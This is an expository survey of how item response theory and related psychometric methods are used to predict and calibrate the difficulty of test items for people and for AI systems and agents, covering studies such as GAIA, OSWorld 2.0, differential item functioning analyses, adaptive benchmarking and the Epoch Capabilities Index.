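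Across individual items, the features explained 77% of the variation in difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated the features' contributions from the same answers they used to check the predictions, so the predictions could be less accurate for new items. Items from the same template also differed somewhat in difficulty, so some incidentals affected it. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested another number-series generator, built around five mental operations, and found that all five helped to predict difficulty.

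Sommer and Arendasy report that generators based on a theory of how people solve the items usually achieve correlations of 0.70 to 0.90 between predicted and estimated difficulty, and that test makers still discard 10 to 30% of the items after piloting. With a method that Arendasy helped to develop, which also blocks features known to distort results, the correlations are 0.89 to 0.96 and test makers discard at most 1% of the items. In simulations, once the correlation reaches about 0.90, a test maker can use predicted difficulties without a pilot and make up for the lost precision with a few extra items. One weakness of templates is that anyone who learns how to solve one can solve every item made from it.

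### Predicting difficulty without a pilot

Most items don't come from a template with known radicals, so test makers have long asked experts to judge their difficulty. In the studies that Sommer and Arendasy review, the correlation between experts' predictions and pilot results ranges from 0.10 or less to 0.80. Experts predict better when they learn how hard earlier items turned out to be, but they still struggle to judge items that are too hard for them to solve.

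Computer analysis of question text has also predicted difficulty poorly on medical licensing exams. In a 2024 competition between 17 teams, the best entry's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the actual order of difficulty (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*). Writers of these exams have to avoid padding, needless complexity and accidental hints, so hard and easy questions look much alike.

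Xiong and colleagues instead asked language models which of two questions examinees would find harder. They compared each question with at least 40 others, in both orders, and turned the results into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model. This model has the same form as the Rasch model, but it compares two items instead of a person and an item. The comparisons generally predicted difficulty better than the same language models' ratings from 0 to 100. Combined with simple item features and data on how language models answered the questions, the comparisons reached rank correlations with difficulty of 0.45 on one exam and 0.49 on another. A single rating from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 did about as well.

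These predictions are far better than the 2024 results but much less precise than a pilot. On the exam with Rasch difficulties, the typical error was about one unit. If each pilot answer gives 0.2 units of information about an item's difficulty, such a prediction is about as precise as an estimate from five answers by people whose abilities are already known. A hundred such answers would reduce the error to about 0.22 units.

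A language model can often describe what makes a question hard without being able to predict which questions are hard. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), Claude Opus 5 studied questions together with their actual difficulty and wrote guidelines for judging new ones. Under these guidelines, a question is easy when all the clues point the same way and hard when the most striking clue is misleading. In one example, a very drowsy patient seems to need a breathing tube but still has a gag reflex, and the right answer is to give fluids. When five commercial models applied the guidelines, all of them ranked new questions by difficulty less accurately than they had without them, some slightly and others considerably.

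Very capable language models may also underestimate how hard questions are for people. Wang and colleagues asked several models to sort reading and writing questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 57% of the hard questions easy and only 5% hard. The older GPT-4.1, in its best setting, correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that Wang and colleagues had trained on about 1,000 questions of known difficulty, predicted difficulty best overall.

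Simulated students offer a way around this problem. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models play classes of students at four levels of proficiency and answer 631 mathematics questions from a US national assessment. The simulated success rates correlated with the real ones at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. Models weaker at mathematics tended to predict the real rates better, perhaps because their mistakes were more like those of students. The questions and the real success rates are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

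More detailed instructions can help strong models too. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, gave each simulated student a random profile of skills, such as being able to borrow from a whole number but not simplify a fraction. With Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, the rank correlation between the simulated item difficulties and those found among 536 real students rose from 0.24 to 0.86. The typical error fell from 6.3 units to 1.3, which is still large. Other models reached rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.83 with the same method. The test had only 15 items, all on subtracting fractions.

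The best results so far come from school subjects, where experts can list the skills an item requires. Predictions for medical exams are weaker, but they could still help test makers decide which items to pilot. If predicted and actual difficulty have a correlation of 0.5, the tenth of new items that a model ranks hardest will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations harder than a typical new item. Piloting those first would fill a gap at the hard end of the scale sooner than piloting items at random.

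## Do tasks that people find harder also prove harder for machines?

Designers of AI benchmarks often grade tasks by how hard people find them, because they can time or question people before any agent has tried the tasks. These grades are suitable for testing agents only if roughly the same tasks are hard for agents. Studies generally find some agreement between human and agent difficulty, but a task's human grade is a poor guide to how an individual agent will do on it.

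### Levels that designers assign

The best-known example of assigned levels is *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for general AI assistants. It contains 466 questions with short factual answers, and most of the questions require searching the web or reading files. They are meant to be simple, if tedious, for people and hard for AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test built from interactive puzzles, was designed with the same aim.

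The person who wrote each GAIA question also answered it and recorded the steps and tools they used. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and combine several tools. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. One Level 1 question asks how many patients a particular clinical trial enrolled, according to a US government website. A Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The solver has to identify the one who looks smaller, find that astronaut's training group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space. The step limits are loose, since the writer of the Level 1 clinical trial question listed eight steps.

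| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| People, success rate | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| People, average time | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |

The levels rank in the same order of difficulty for people and for the models of 2023, but the gaps between them differ. In log odds, the units of the Rasch scale, the step from Level 1 to Level 2 was about 0.3 for people and 1.4 for GPT-4 with plugins. The human figures probably understate the differences between levels. Two people checked each new question, and Mialon and colleagues calculated human success only on questions that at least one checker had answered correctly. The share of questions that passed this check unchanged fell from 75% at Level 1 to 47% at Level 3.

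Agents have improved greatly since then. In October 2025 the best agent on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions. If those questions have the same mix of levels as the full set, the agent must have solved nearly half of the Level 2 and 3 questions combined, even if it solved every Level 1 question. Newer agents probably score higher. An overall score doesn't show whether the three levels still differ as much in difficulty for agents as they did in 2023.

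### Short tasks that stay hard for agents

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, compares human and agent difficulty task by task. It tests agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent in June 2026, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

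XLANG Lab grouped the tasks by how long a skilled person would need, which two annotators estimated by timing each task. It called tasks under 30 minutes easy, those from 30 minutes to two hours medium, and longer ones hard. It graded difficulty for agents by the partial credit they earned for passing checkpoints within a task. A task was hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the credit, and easy if they averaged more than 70%.

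By this measure, 44.4% of the human-easy tasks were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 76.3% of the hard ones. This is the expected order, but only 11.1% of the human-easy tasks were also easy for agents. The only group sizes that fit these percentages and add up to 108 tasks are 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard, so the 44.4% is four tasks out of nine and the 11.1% is one. With so few tasks, the true share of human-easy tasks that are hard for agents could plausibly be from about 19% to 73%. The gap between medium and hard tasks is better supported, at about two standard errors.

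Full completion also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. But the time people need only partly explained the results, whereas it is the main influence on agents' success on METR's software tasks.

Some short tasks are hard for agents because of how agents see the screen. In one booking task, an advertisement with a close button drifts across the page. A person can easily follow it with the mouse and close it. An agent takes a screenshot, works out where the button is and clicks there, but by then the button has moved. Video editing tasks are hard for a similar reason. A person can play the video and see at once whether a cut looks right, but an agent has to judge from a few still images. Part of the difficulty comes from the harness, which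 supplies separate screenshots and pauses for three seconds after every action. An agent that received continuous video might find the same tasks much easier.

Other failures have more to do with losing track of a task. In a purchasing task, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is busy with another request, and a later message changes the budget. Agents often carried on with their original plan. They spent less than 7% of their actions on noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

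### When an item is harder for one group than for another

Psychometricians have long studied differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when an item's difficulty differs between groups of equal ability. For example, a wordy mathematics problem may be harder for pupils who are still learning the language of the test, even if they are as good at mathematics as their classmates. Test makers look for such items mainly to keep tests fair.

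Suppose an item has a difficulty of b = 0 for people and b = 2 for machines. Under the Rasch model, a person with ability θ = 1 solves it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, while a machine with the same ability solves it with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 27%. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference like this one, which remains after the analyst has matched the groups on ability. Raw success rates alone cannot show DIF, since a machine with θ = 3 would also succeed 73% of the time.

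A gap of two units is large, but gaps of more than one unit are common even when language models answer the same questions in different languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), 48.3% of the items in a multilingual set of school mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, and the average shift was 1.14 units.

An item shows no DIF if it has the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups. When this holds for a whole test, psychometricians call the test measurement invariant. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and language models are valid only if the test is measurement invariant. If it isn't, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in language models, if they have the trait at all.

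Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for DIF in a chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice items. They compared results from 931 high-school students and six chatbots, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, each of which took the test 20 times. Average scores were close, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the two groups' success rates across the 22 items were almost uncorrelated (about −0.07). The table shows four of the items.

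| Item | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a solution's concentration through several steps | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| Apply the conservation of matter to a reaction | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| Interpret a diagram of particles in a solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| Infer from the wording how gas volumes relate | 78.3% | 36.5% |

Zeinfeld and colleagues used logistic regression to check whether students and chatbots with the same score on the rest of the test had different chances of answering each item correctly. This method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items, and 10 of 40 items in the mathematics part of a university entrance exam. To measure false positives, they repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots. These runs flagged no entrance exam items, but more than 10% of them flagged each of three chemistry items. Those three items were only weakly related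 to the rest of the test, and one of them was among the 10 chemistry items flagged in the original analysis.

Two chemistry experts then studied the flagged items. They concluded that chatbots do better on items that require applying a rule and avoiding a common misconception, such as the idea that table salt is made of neutral atoms. Students did better with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts knew which group each item favoured and did not examine the unflagged items, so their explanations may fit other items equally well. The older chatbots also scored much lower than the newer ones, so some of these weaknesses may have largely disappeared.

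Matching people and machines on ability is circular because it requires items that work alike for both groups, and the analysis is meant to identify those items. Imagine a test with four items, all with b = 0 for people. A group of equally able machines solves items A and B 73% of the time and items C and D 27% of the time. At least three explanations fit these results exactly.

| Assumption | Machines' ability θ | A and B, difficulty for machines | C and D, difficulty for machines |
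|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work alike for both groups | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C and D work alike for both groups | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| The differences cancel out on average | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The results show that C and D are two units harder than A and B for machines, although all four are equally hard for people. They cannot show which pair's difficulty differs between people and machines, or whether the machines are more or less able than a person with θ = 0. More answers to the same four items would not help.

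Analysts usually settle the matter by choosing anchor items on other grounds. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), a study of political attitudes, used four anchor questions that the researchers expected to work alike across racial groups. Such expectations are harder to justify when comparing machines with people, because no established theory explains which tasks should be equally hard for both. Zeinfeld and colleagues in effect assumed that the other items, taken together, work alike for both groups, which is doubtful because nearly half of the chemistry items were flagged.

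### Predicting human difficulty and sharing it

A language model can predict which items people will fail, or it can fail the same items itself. Researchers often discuss both as alignment with human difficulty, but neither implies the other. An experienced teacher, for example, can predict which sums a class will get wrong without getting any of them wrong. Good predictions help people who write tests for people, but a test of agents needs evidence of whether agents fail the items that people fail.

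Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, examined both questions with 21 language models and four exams with difficulty values from real test takers. They first showed each model the items with their correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. They then had the models take the exams, treated the 21 models as a class of students, and used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each item was for them. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with human difficulty. The last two columns show the share of items that at least about 90% of the models answered correctly.

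| Exam | Items | Models' predictions | Models' own failures | Solved by nearly all models, all items | Solved by nearly all models, hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

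The models' predictions and their own failures both correlate with human difficulty at 0.28 on average, although Li and colleagues write that the failures matched it even less well than the predictions did. If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.28 means that when one of two items is harder for people, it is also harder for models about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

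The last two columns would be equal if human difficulty made no difference to the models, and on the medical exam they nearly are. Human difficulty did matter in mathematics, where nearly all models solved 54.6% of all items but only 32.2% of the items people found hardest.

The low correlation on the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. Three quarters of its items were so easy for the models that the models' scores barely differ from item to item. A harder medical exam might have shown more agreement.

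Although the two averages are the same, the models' predictions were only weakly related to their own failures. Li and colleagues tested whether a model gives higher difficulty ratings to items that it later gets wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.56. Asking the models to play students of different levels and averaging their predictions raised the correlation with human difficulty from 0.28 to 0.35. But when models played weak students in the exams themselves, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, so predictions can improve while the pattern of failures stays the same.

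The prediction results resemble those from other exams. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but the ratings were too low overall and much less accurate for questions with pictures.

Studies of the models' own failures find somewhat higher correlations for some tasks:

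- In *RIDE* (2025), the rank correlation between difficulty ratings and the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions was −0.52, where a minus sign means that models did worse on questions rated harder. Language models can assign ratings on this scale too, so the ratings may not be purely human.
- *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 with human success rates on intermediate English reading questions, but low ones on a US national school assessment.
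- *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language, and found an average rank correlation of 0.52. It compared scores on whole tasks, which are less noisy than results on single items.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analysed 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. How hard human experts found the marking had no detectable effect on how well models did it, and some of the easiest tasks for people were the hardest for models. However, all 890 results concern the same ten exam questions, too few to rule out a moderate relation.

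Agreement between human and machine difficulty may also depend on how strong the model is. On 18 story analogies in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), the smallest model, GPT-4o-mini, came closest to the human pattern of easy and hard items. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, each of which also had three human judgements. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three judgements got right and 17.8% of the 43 that all three got wrong. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43, so human failure was a sign of likely failure for Aya but not for Sol.

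### Do machines still fail easy tasks?

In 2024 Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the larger language models of the time had improved most on tasks that people consider hard, but still failed some that people consider easy. This contradicts what users often assume, that a system which solves hard problems will also solve easy ones. The study found no level of human difficulty at which the models were completely reliable.

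Later exam results look better. Li and colleagues took the third of items that people found easiest and counted those that more than half of the models failed. They found none on the medical exam or the SAT reading and writing test, 0.4% on the Cambridge test and 1.3% in SAT mathematics. This count leaves out items that half the models or fewer failed, so a particular model may still be unreliable on easy questions.

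Failures on easy tasks are more common outside ordinary exam questions. Examples include the chatbots' trouble with chemistry diagrams and the four short computer tasks on which agents earned little credit. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) collects everyday trick questions, such as whether to walk to a car wash, which is no use if the car stays at home. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7, failed some of these questions, but not always the same ones. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. A list of easy tasks that one model fails may therefore be of little use for testing another.

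### When human grading is still useful

Human grades are most useful for a first draft of a test. An evaluator with no agent results can use them to choose tasks with a wide range of difficulty, then run several agents of different strengths. If success falls steadily as the human grade rises, the grades are good enough for reporting results. A task needs checking if agents' success on it is far from their success on other tasks of the same grade. It may have a wrong answer key or an unsuitable harness, or it may require something that is easy for people and hard for agents.

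Levels work better than grades for single tasks, because exceptions partly cancel out when a level contains enough tasks. If an agent solves about half the tasks in a level, its success rate has a standard error of about 17 percentage points with 9 tasks (the number of short tasks in OSWorld 2.0) and about 6 points with 75 (the number of questions in GAIA's Level 3). Levels are also easier to interpret when their tasks make similar demands. If the short tasks involve moving images and the long ones only text, an evaluator cannot tell whether success depends on length or on vision.

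A company that wants to give simple work to an agent should test the agent on that work, since it may fail tasks that people grade as easy. Human grades are better than agents' results for ranking the hardest tasks. No model completed any of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people longer than 163 minutes, so pass-or-fail results cannot rank those tasks, but human working times can.

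## Can difficulty be calibrated from the results of AI systems?

An evaluator who doubts human grades of difficulty can estimate difficulty from the results of AI systems instead. The evaluator runs many systems on the same items, records each success and failure, and fits an IRT model to the results, as a test maker does with a pilot sample of people. An item that only the strongest systems solve gets a high b, whether or not people find it hard. On the chemistry test described earlier, the question about a solution's concentration would count as easy and the particle diagram as hard.

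*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of IRT on language tasks to a 2016 study by Lalor, Wu and Yu. That study estimated difficulty from people's answers, but by 2019 the same researchers were using answers from "artificial crowds" of AI models instead. Also in 2019, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated machine-learning classifiers as test takers and each case to be classified as an item. tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) uses IRT to estimate a language model's score on a large benchmark from a small fixed selection of its questions.

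### An adaptive test for language models

A fixed selection gives weak and strong models the same questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptive test instead. The team fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of six benchmarks of short questions, such as MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense), using public results from 102 language models. Their program then runs the same loop as adaptive tests for people, choosing the most informative unused item each time, until it has asked a set number of questions. It therefore favours items that discriminate sharply and are close to the tested model's level.

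Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on six models during training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains, and test them to see whether it is still improving. The earliest checkpoints do little better than chance and the last are fairly capable, so no fixed set of questions suits them all.

The table compares the adaptive test with two simpler methods that use random questions. Rank error is the difference between a model's actual rank on one benchmark and the rank predicted from its results on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is the total distance the score moves up and down between checkpoints, divided by its overall change during training.

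| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, random items | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| IRT estimate, random items | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| IRT estimate, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 10 items, the adaptive test's scores fluctuate about as little as an average over 500 random items. With 500 items, all three methods predict ranks about equally well, but the adaptive test's scores still fluctuate only half as much as those of the other two. This improvement comes entirely from the choice of items, not from IRT scoring.

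This explains why researchers disagree about IRT. Madaan and colleagues called it a "false promise" for language models because IRT-based short tests gave unstable scores. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in tinyBenchmarks. With 100 questions, tinyBenchmarks predicted ranks nearly as well as the adaptive test (an error of 9.8 compared with 8.7), but its fluctuation was 30.5, compared with 6.1 for the adaptive test and 19.8 for a plain average of random questions.

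The program can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. When testing one model on HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues set the acceptable error at the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. The test needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway, so a test of fixed length would have had too many questions at some checkpoints or too few at others.

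None of the six models was an agent, and short questions are cheap to run. Shortening a test saves more money when it is used on agents. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running one agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

### Separating the model from the harness

Calibrating agent tasks is harder because public results are scattered. Each leaderboard lists its own combinations of model and harness, and few combinations appear on more than one. The same models and harnesses do recur separately, however. Ge and colleagues therefore divide an agent's ability into two parts:

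P = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so this is the Rasch model with a sum in place of θ. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 attempts a task with b = 1.5. Its probability of success is σ(0.3), or 57%, in a harness that adds 0.8 to its ability, and σ(−0.7), or 33%, in one that subtracts 0.2.

The formula implies that switching to the better harness multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 for every model and every task. That is a strong assumption, since a harness might suit one model and hinder another. To test it, Ge and colleagues hid some of the results and predicted them from the rest. The formula predicted them almost as well as a standard IRT model that gives each pairing of model and harness its own ability. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail as developers increasingly train models together with specialised harnesses.

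The data come from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. SWE-bench Pro is a harder test of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks in a command-line terminal. In GSO, agents must speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version without breaking it.

Ge and colleagues also predict the difficulty of tasks that no agent has attempted. They build on a method that Truong and colleagues called amortised because one calibration can be used to estimate the difficulty of many later questions. A language model turns the text of a question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. A linear formula then calculates b by weighting these numbers and adding them up, much as the number-series researchers added up the contributions of each rule.

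For coding tasks, the problem statement leaves out much of what an agent will face, so Ge and colleagues added the reference solution to the embedding. They also had a language model grade each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easily someone could verify the result. For this grading, they also gave the model the tests and the state of the software project. They first estimated the difficulty b for tasks with known results, then fitted the formula that predicts b from the features.

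The table shows how well the predictions ranked results that Ge and colleagues had held back. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The baselines are simple averages, such as the agent's success rate on other tasks when the task is new. The upper limit comes from an IRT model that had access to the held-back results.

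| What was new | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
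| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Predictions for new agents close 80 to 88% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. Each of these agents was a new combination of a model and a harness that both had earlier results. The method needs those results, so it cannot predict how a newly released model will do. Predictions close 30 to 54% of the gap for new tasks and a little under 40% for new benchmarks. For new benchmarks, the language model's grades worked better alone than together with the embeddings.

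The extra material helped more on some benchmarks than on others. With embeddings of the problem statement alone, which is Truong and colleagues' method, the score for new tasks on SWE-bench Verified was 0.755, and adding the reference solution raised it to 0.824. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the solution made no real difference (0.776 without it and 0.767 with it). A benchmark designer usually has a reference solution and tests before running any agent, so the better predictions take little extra work. They are good enough to show which draft tasks are likely to be hard, but the designer still needs results from agents to calibrate the tasks' difficulty.

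Ge and colleagues also used the split abilities to start an adaptive test. They held back 30 combinations on SWE-bench Verified and used the sum of each one's two abilities as the first estimate. Before the agent attempted any tasks, this estimate was off by 0.79 units on average. Testing on random tasks without a starting estimate took about 10 tasks to become as accurate. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate and the adaptive choice of tasks no longer made the results more accurate than random testing. If all tasks cost the same, 40 of them would cost about $28 to $40.

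### Finding faulty items

A wrong answer key makes an item look very hard. Strong models are marked wrong for the right answer, while weak models sometimes match the key by guessing, so the item discriminates poorly and an adaptive test tends to avoid it. Hofmann and colleagues used other researchers' checks of MMLU to count the mislabelled questions their program picked. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

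Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the same pattern to search for faulty items. They gave 114 models about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks have ordinary multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science. In the other four, the model has to pick the best of two or more answers to a request. Land and Bikel fitted the four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit, d, to the three-parameter formula:

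P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a sound item, d should be near 1, because a strong enough model will almost always succeed. Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d = 0, the curve falls from c towards zero as ability rises, so stronger models match the answer key less often. If this curve fits the results better, the item is suspect.

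The check flagged 874 of the 19,164 items analysed, about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed the answers together with other strong models' judgements and classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or as having no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These shares imply that nearly 7% of all the items were faulty and that the check missed roughly two in five of them. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those without a single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key.

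The check flagged under 1% of items in the school mathematics set, 4% in GPQA Diamond (expert-written science questions), and 32% in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. RM-Bench paired short correct answers with long answers containing planted errors, and the long answer was sometimes better despite its error. Test makers had copied other faulty items from older benchmarks without checking them. In a question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

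A reviewer still has to check each flagged item. On a sound but tricky question, weak models may answer at random while stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, and the results would look just like those from a wrong answer key. GPT-5.4 might choose that answer too, so its verdicts are weaker evidence than an expert's. It was also one of the 114 models, although removing it hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items.

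The method also needs many test takers. Of the 100 most suspicious items, 98 were mislabelled when all 114 models were used, 90 with 29 models, and 71 with 7. The WebArena table has results from only 14 agents. Agent tasks also go wrong in other ways, since most have no answer key. Ge and colleagues note that automatic tests in coding benchmarks sometimes check for things that are not in the problem statement. Such a test can reject good solutions from strong and weak agents alike, and the faulty task then looks the same in the results as a very hard one.

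Faulty keys can also help reveal that a model has learned a benchmark's answers. Land and Bikel examined reward models, which score other models' answers during training. On the benchmarks that compare answers, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect keys, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks.

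### Whole benchmarks as items

Many companies publish a model's overall scores but not its result on each item. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of Epoch AI's work on a common scale, therefore treats each benchmark as if it were a single item. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

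This is the two-parameter formula, with a score between 0 and 100% in place of the chance of success. A shallow slope on a single item suggests that the item separates test takers poorly, but on a benchmark it can mean that the tasks vary widely in difficulty. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML (slope 0.08), a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

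The formula can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if a third model has taken a benchmark with each. Suppose an old model scores 30% on benchmark A and a middle model scores 80%. On the harder benchmark B, the middle model scores 20% and a new model scores 70%. The capability gap between two models on the same benchmark is the difference in their log odds divided by the benchmark's slope. If both slopes are 0.1, each gap is 22 points, so the new model is about 45 points above the old one. If the slope of benchmark B were 0.12, the gap there would be only 19 points. Errors add up along such a chain, so comparisons between distant generations are less certain than those between neighbouring ones.

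Epoch AI's original analysis used 1,324 scores, which covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Epoch AI chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, so a miss of five percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 98%. Its error bars show how far each value could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, which does not translate into a probability.

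In November 2026 the index switched to a Bayesian model, which produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of a single best set. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, give two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. Each AI model now has an interval that contains its true capability with 90% probability, if the assumptions hold. The probability that one AI model is more capable than another is the share of plausible sets in which it is ahead.

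The revision also assumes, more realistically, that scores vary less near 0% and 100%, and it gives each benchmark its own noise level. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they vary by about 4 points around 95% and 2 around 99%. An AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, whereas the original analysis accepted four scores of any size.

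The new model still cannot handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. The data do not determine these replacement values, and Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the index.

### How the scale depends on the sample

Calibrating difficulty from the results of AI systems requires no human data and predicts held-out results better than averages do. But the estimated difficulties depend on which kinds of system are in the sample, because different kinds struggle with different tasks.

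Suppose two families of agents all have the same ability, θ = 0. For one family, task A has a difficulty of −1 and task B a difficulty of 1, and for the other family the values are reversed. If three quarters of the sample come from the first family, 62% of the agents solve task A and 38% solve task B, and the Rasch model gives the tasks difficulties of about −0.5 and 0.5. If three quarters come from the second family, the two difficulties swap.

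Epoch AI compared models' actual benchmark scores with those its formula predicted. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. SWE-bench Verified would therefore look easier relative to GeoBench in a sample made up mainly of Claude models than in a sample of Gemini models.

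Difficulties also change as new systems arrive. Epoch AI thinks it has probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular recalibration because every item that no model in the sample solved gets the same difficulty. A better harness, such as one that supplies continuous video, could also make some tasks easier but not others.

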